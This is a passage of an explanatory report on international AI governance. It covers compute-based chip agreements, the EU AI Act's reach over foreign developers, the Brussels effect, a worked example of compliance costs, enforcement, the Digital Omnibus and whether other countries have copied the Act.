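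Withholding chips also encourages countries to build their own supply chains. If they succeed, the original suppliers lose sales and influence over how the chips are used. Belfield replies that export controls have already created this incentive and that a full Chinese alternative is years or decades away. Huawei's small output supports that timeline. But current controls give mainly China a reason to find substitutes, while the agreement would give one to every country that failed certification. A Chinese chipmaker would then have more customers and more money to improve its chips.

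Sastry and colleagues worry that a government or international body that controlled access to compute could favour particular companies or suppress dissent, and that hackers might exploit a remote off switch. They would limit controls to industrial-scale AI computing and add legal safeguards. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so most computer users would notice nothing. This limit addresses worries about everyday privacy well, but it addresses worries about concentrated power less well because frontier development depends on these few chips. The design by Trager and colleagues spreads authority more widely by leaving enforcement to many national governments, though those with the largest markets would have the most influence.

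Poorer states could lose access to chips because they can't afford a capable regulator. They also start with less influence. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe states' ability to govern AI through compute as uneven around the world, because it depends on having computing capacity in their territory. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement could draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides countries into haves and have-nots.

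Trager and colleagues would let a poorer state ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while the state kept the power to punish them. ICAO offers similar help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. Such help would make certification cheaper, but it wouldn't provide compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some existing capacity for poorer countries at subsidised prices, because many lack the electricity and other infrastructure for large data centres. Without a funded commitment to provide compute, a poorer government could reasonably see certification as a cost with uncertain benefits.

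### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Governments have adopted some of the components, mostly through national measures and voluntary cooperation. In 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members test frontier models and share methods. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. Countries that stay out face no penalty under either arrangement.

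The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have each imposed binding chip export controls. These controls target particular countries and buyers, especially in China. They could provide the mechanisms for a Secure Chips Agreement, but they are meant to slow rivals, and a friendly country doesn't have to regulate frontier AI to receive chips.

Customer checks matter most in the United States, which has moved away from requiring them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed officials to require American compute providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues had hoped to extend these requirements to domestic customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

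As of December 2026, no government appears to require international certification of another country's frontier AI rules before exporting chips to it or importing AI from it. Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the structure of such a system within six months of a global summit. Belfield's estimate of years or decades looks more realistic. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

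## Whether the EU AI Act spreads European rules or drives developers away

The EU can reach foreign developers without an international agreement because its AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly sets conditions for access to the EU market. Supporters hope companies will find it easiest to follow the Act everywhere, which would raise standards even in permissive jurisdictions. Critics expect developers to keep their products, or their whole business, out of Europe.

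### Whom the Act covers

Under *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that "placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

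Every provider must document its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as GPT-4 was, poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft.

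A French company that trained its model in the Gulf and sold it in Paris would therefore have the same duties as before, unless it left the EU market. A developer that supplies other companies can also explicitly exclude distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *commission releases ai act guidelines and meta wont sign code of practice*. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that firms might avoid only the copyright rules by processing copyrighted works outside the EU and exploiting uncertainty about how far European copyright law reaches, even though the resulting model may still affect the EU market.

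The Act probably does not cover a model that a company builds and uses only internally, outside the EU, if neither the model nor its output enters the EU. It also excludes military systems, models made solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product's release.

The rules are less clear when internal use has some connection to Europe. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for third parties or affects people's rights in the EU. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

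Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the question open. In one of his examples, a foreign developer uses an internal AI system abroad to automate its research, then shares the results with staff in its European office. The Act could plausibly apply because it covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but a developer could avoid this by keeping the results from its European staff. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The gap matters because, as Pistillo notes, the models that companies use internally are often their most capable.

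### When EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that a jurisdiction's rules spread through the market under five conditions. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted them to AI:

- **Market size.** The EU must be too valuable to abandon. They put its share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and noted that multinational companies dominate the industry.
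- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU needs the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them. They rated its expertise highly but were unsure that national authorities would have enough staff.
- **Strict rules.** If another large market is stricter, companies will follow that one instead. They expected the EU to be stricter than the United States and possibly China.
- **Inelastic demand.** Customers must not disappear when rules raise prices or reduce quality. European consumers won't emigrate to get a better chatbot, but developers might launch elsewhere first.
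- **Costly differentiation.** Making a separate version for the EU must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The last condition depends largely on the stage of production at which the two versions diverge. Tesla restricted Autopilot in Europe with a software update and didn't change its cars elsewhere. But if a rule affects how a developer trains a large model, a second version might require a second training run, which could make it cheaper to offer one compliant model everywhere.

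Siegmann and Anderljung used this reasoning to predict which requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring or medical devices, would spread de facto. They also looked at the rules for less risky systems and the outright bans:

| Requirement | Expected spread | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management and documentation | Fairly likely | Once a company has paid to set these up, using them elsewhere costs little |
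| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Fairly likely | Improvements often change the underlying model |
| Training data standards | Possible | Changes come early in development, but a demand for local data would force separate versions |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | Weak | A company can show the notice only to European users |
| Banned uses | Unlikely | A company can simply not offer the product in the EU |

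The effect also depends on the type of product. They expected a strong effect for medical devices because manufacturers already tend to make one product for the world. They expected little effect in credit scoring or policing, where markets are mostly national or regional.

Siegmann and Anderljung identified four routes for de jure spread. Governments might copy the Act because they think it is good, or adopt its ideas through international standards bodies. Multinationals that already comply might lobby for the same rules at home, so that local rivals face them too. The EU might also make trade conditional on similar laws, though Siegmann and Anderljung found this implausible for AI. They thought copying was most likely in smaller countries with close trade ties to the EU, plausible in China for rules on private companies, and much less likely in the US Congress.

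All this concerned the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung discussed proposals to add such rules and expected a de facto effect for at least some of these models. They didn't assess the duties that now matter most to frontier developers.

### One product, two products or none

A company's choice depends on a few numbers. Suppose an American developer earns €200 million a year in the EU and €800 million elsewhere, before the costs below. (All figures are invented.) Complying with the Act costs €60 million. Selling the compliant version worldwide loses another €30 million outside the EU because some customers prefer the unrestricted product. Maintaining a separate EU version avoids that loss but costs €50 million.

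With one compliant product, the company makes €1,000 million minus €60 million and €30 million, or €910 million. The other cases work the same way:

| Case | One compliant product | Separate EU version | Leave the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | **€910m** | €890m | €800m |
| Separate version costs only €5m | €910m | **€935m** | €800m |
| EU profit is only €70m | €780m | €760m | **€800m** |

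The first row shows a Brussels effect. In the second, the company stays in Europe but its customers elsewhere get no benefit from EU rules, and in the third it withdraws. The company stays if its EU profit exceeds the compliance cost plus the cost of the cheaper way of serving other markets, a total of €90 million with the starting figures. A compliance cost above €170 million would also drive the company out, even with €200 million of EU profit.

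Moving the data centre abroad might save on electricity or tax, but the company would still have to pay the €60 million for as long as it sold in the EU.

### What companies have done

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI develops its models mainly in the United States, so the threat was to withdraw a product rather than move development.

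OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The code is voluntary and sets out measures that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and providers that don't sign the code must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply.

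The signatures count against predictions of a mass exit. They are weaker evidence of a Brussels effect, because several of the companies had already promised in 2024 to publish policies for managing severe risks. To establish one, researchers would need to find a developer that changed a model or a safety procedure outside the EU because of the Act.

Companies have withheld or delayed products in Europe, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. In 2023, Google delayed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot by months after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. Meta paused its European AI assistant in 2024 after the same regulator objected to training on users' posts. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports research linking slower releases to privacy law more generally.

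Apple's dispute with the European Commission is about competition law, and neither side blamed the AI Act. In June 2026 Apple said that its new Siri AI would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reports that Apple wanted to phase in its solution over 18 months. The Commission called this a request for an exemption and said that nothing in the law prevented a launch.

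Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that some suppliers would delay European launches because of AI regulation. Some did delay, but the clearest cases were due to other laws. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, so they can't have directly caused earlier delays, although companies may have been cautious because they knew the duties were coming.

No frontier developer appears to have moved its development out of the EU because of the Act. This is fairly weak evidence that the Act doesn't drive developers away, since few were based there, but Mistral has stayed in France. Austria also proposed hosting Anthropic, which would have brought a developer into the EU.

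The effect on start-ups and new investment is harder to judge because founders rarely announce that they decided not to start a company in Europe. The Act could plausibly discourage some of them. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system, which providers of high-risk systems need, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimate of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. These sums would be negligible for a frontier developer but noticeable for a small company selling several such systems.

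But the high-risk requirements are not in force, so they could have affected only founders who anticipated them. Europe's shallow capital markets, which Bradford blames for much of its technology gap, are a more established obstacle to start-ups. Electricity prices and planning rules probably affect where large data centres are built more than the Act does, because a developer can sell in Europe from a data centre anywhere.

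### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

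Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

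Weak enforcement would give the developer in the example a fourth option, selling in Europe without complying. If its worldwide turnover were €4 billion, the largest fine would be €120 million. Complying costs €90 million, so ignoring the rules would cost less on average unless the developer saw at least a 75% chance of the full fine. If the Commission would also shut it out of the EU for a year, that threshold would fall to about 28%. The power to block sales therefore deters much more than the fine alone, but only if companies expect to be caught. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

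The EU has meanwhile postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some requirements where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. But Gao Ya, writing for the Chinese news outlet Yicai in August 2026, notes that it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent.

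Defenders of the Omnibus argue that it corrects excessive costs. The technical standards companies needed were late, and many national authorities were not ready. Gao reports that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their official contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Under the original timetable, companies would have had to pay for compliance before anyone could tell them precisely what it required.

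In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. The American government was also threatening tariffs over European digital regulation. The EU then delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. Critics see this as a concession to companies that had warned of lost investment and products withheld from Europe, and the lobbying seems to have partly succeeded.

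Both accounts are probably true in part, but fear of losing frontier developers does not explain the result well. The EU kept to its schedule for the general-purpose rules, which bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most directly. The delay mainly helped businesses that build or use AI for particular purposes such as hiring, many of them European. It also weakened the Brussels effect for now, since companies have less reason to redesign products worldwide for rules that the EU has not yet applied and might change again.

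### Whether other countries have copied the Act

Researchers disagree about whether the Act has had much influence abroad. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a Brussels effect like that of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, but also reports concerns that European rules fit poorly in countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developing economies will choose a model mainly by how cheap it is to adopt. It presents India's approach, which combines public digital infrastructure with light regulation, as a cheaper competitor to the EU's.

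*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) raises a different objection. It calls the Brussels effect a "myth" because a company that follows European rules to keep its customers doesn't necessarily endorse European values. This is a good reply to anyone who treats market power as proof of legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the rules fail to spread. A foreign user might also benefit from a safer model, whatever the developer's motives.

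Laws passed elsewhere offer mixed evidence that the EU's rules are spreading. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU Act in placing extra duties on "high-impact" systems and requiring some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but its fines are far smaller. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no penalties. Similarity is also poor evidence of copying, because other countries were already working on AI rules before the EU adopted its Act in 2024. Brazil's lower house approved an AI bill in 2021, and China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022.

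European rules can also spread through contracts, without a new law. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examines how the Act affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. A Kenyan financial technology company, for example, might need to show a European client how it governs its AI, even where the Act does not clearly apply to it. This pressure does not affect developers that sell nothing in Europe.

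The United States matters most for frontier AI, and Siegmann and Anderljung's doubts that its federal government would copy the Act have held up so far. California has legislated on frontier models, but its law goes further than the Act in one respect, because it explicitly names internal use. The EU is now trying diplomacy as well. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU had failed to persuade President Trump, but it renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections.
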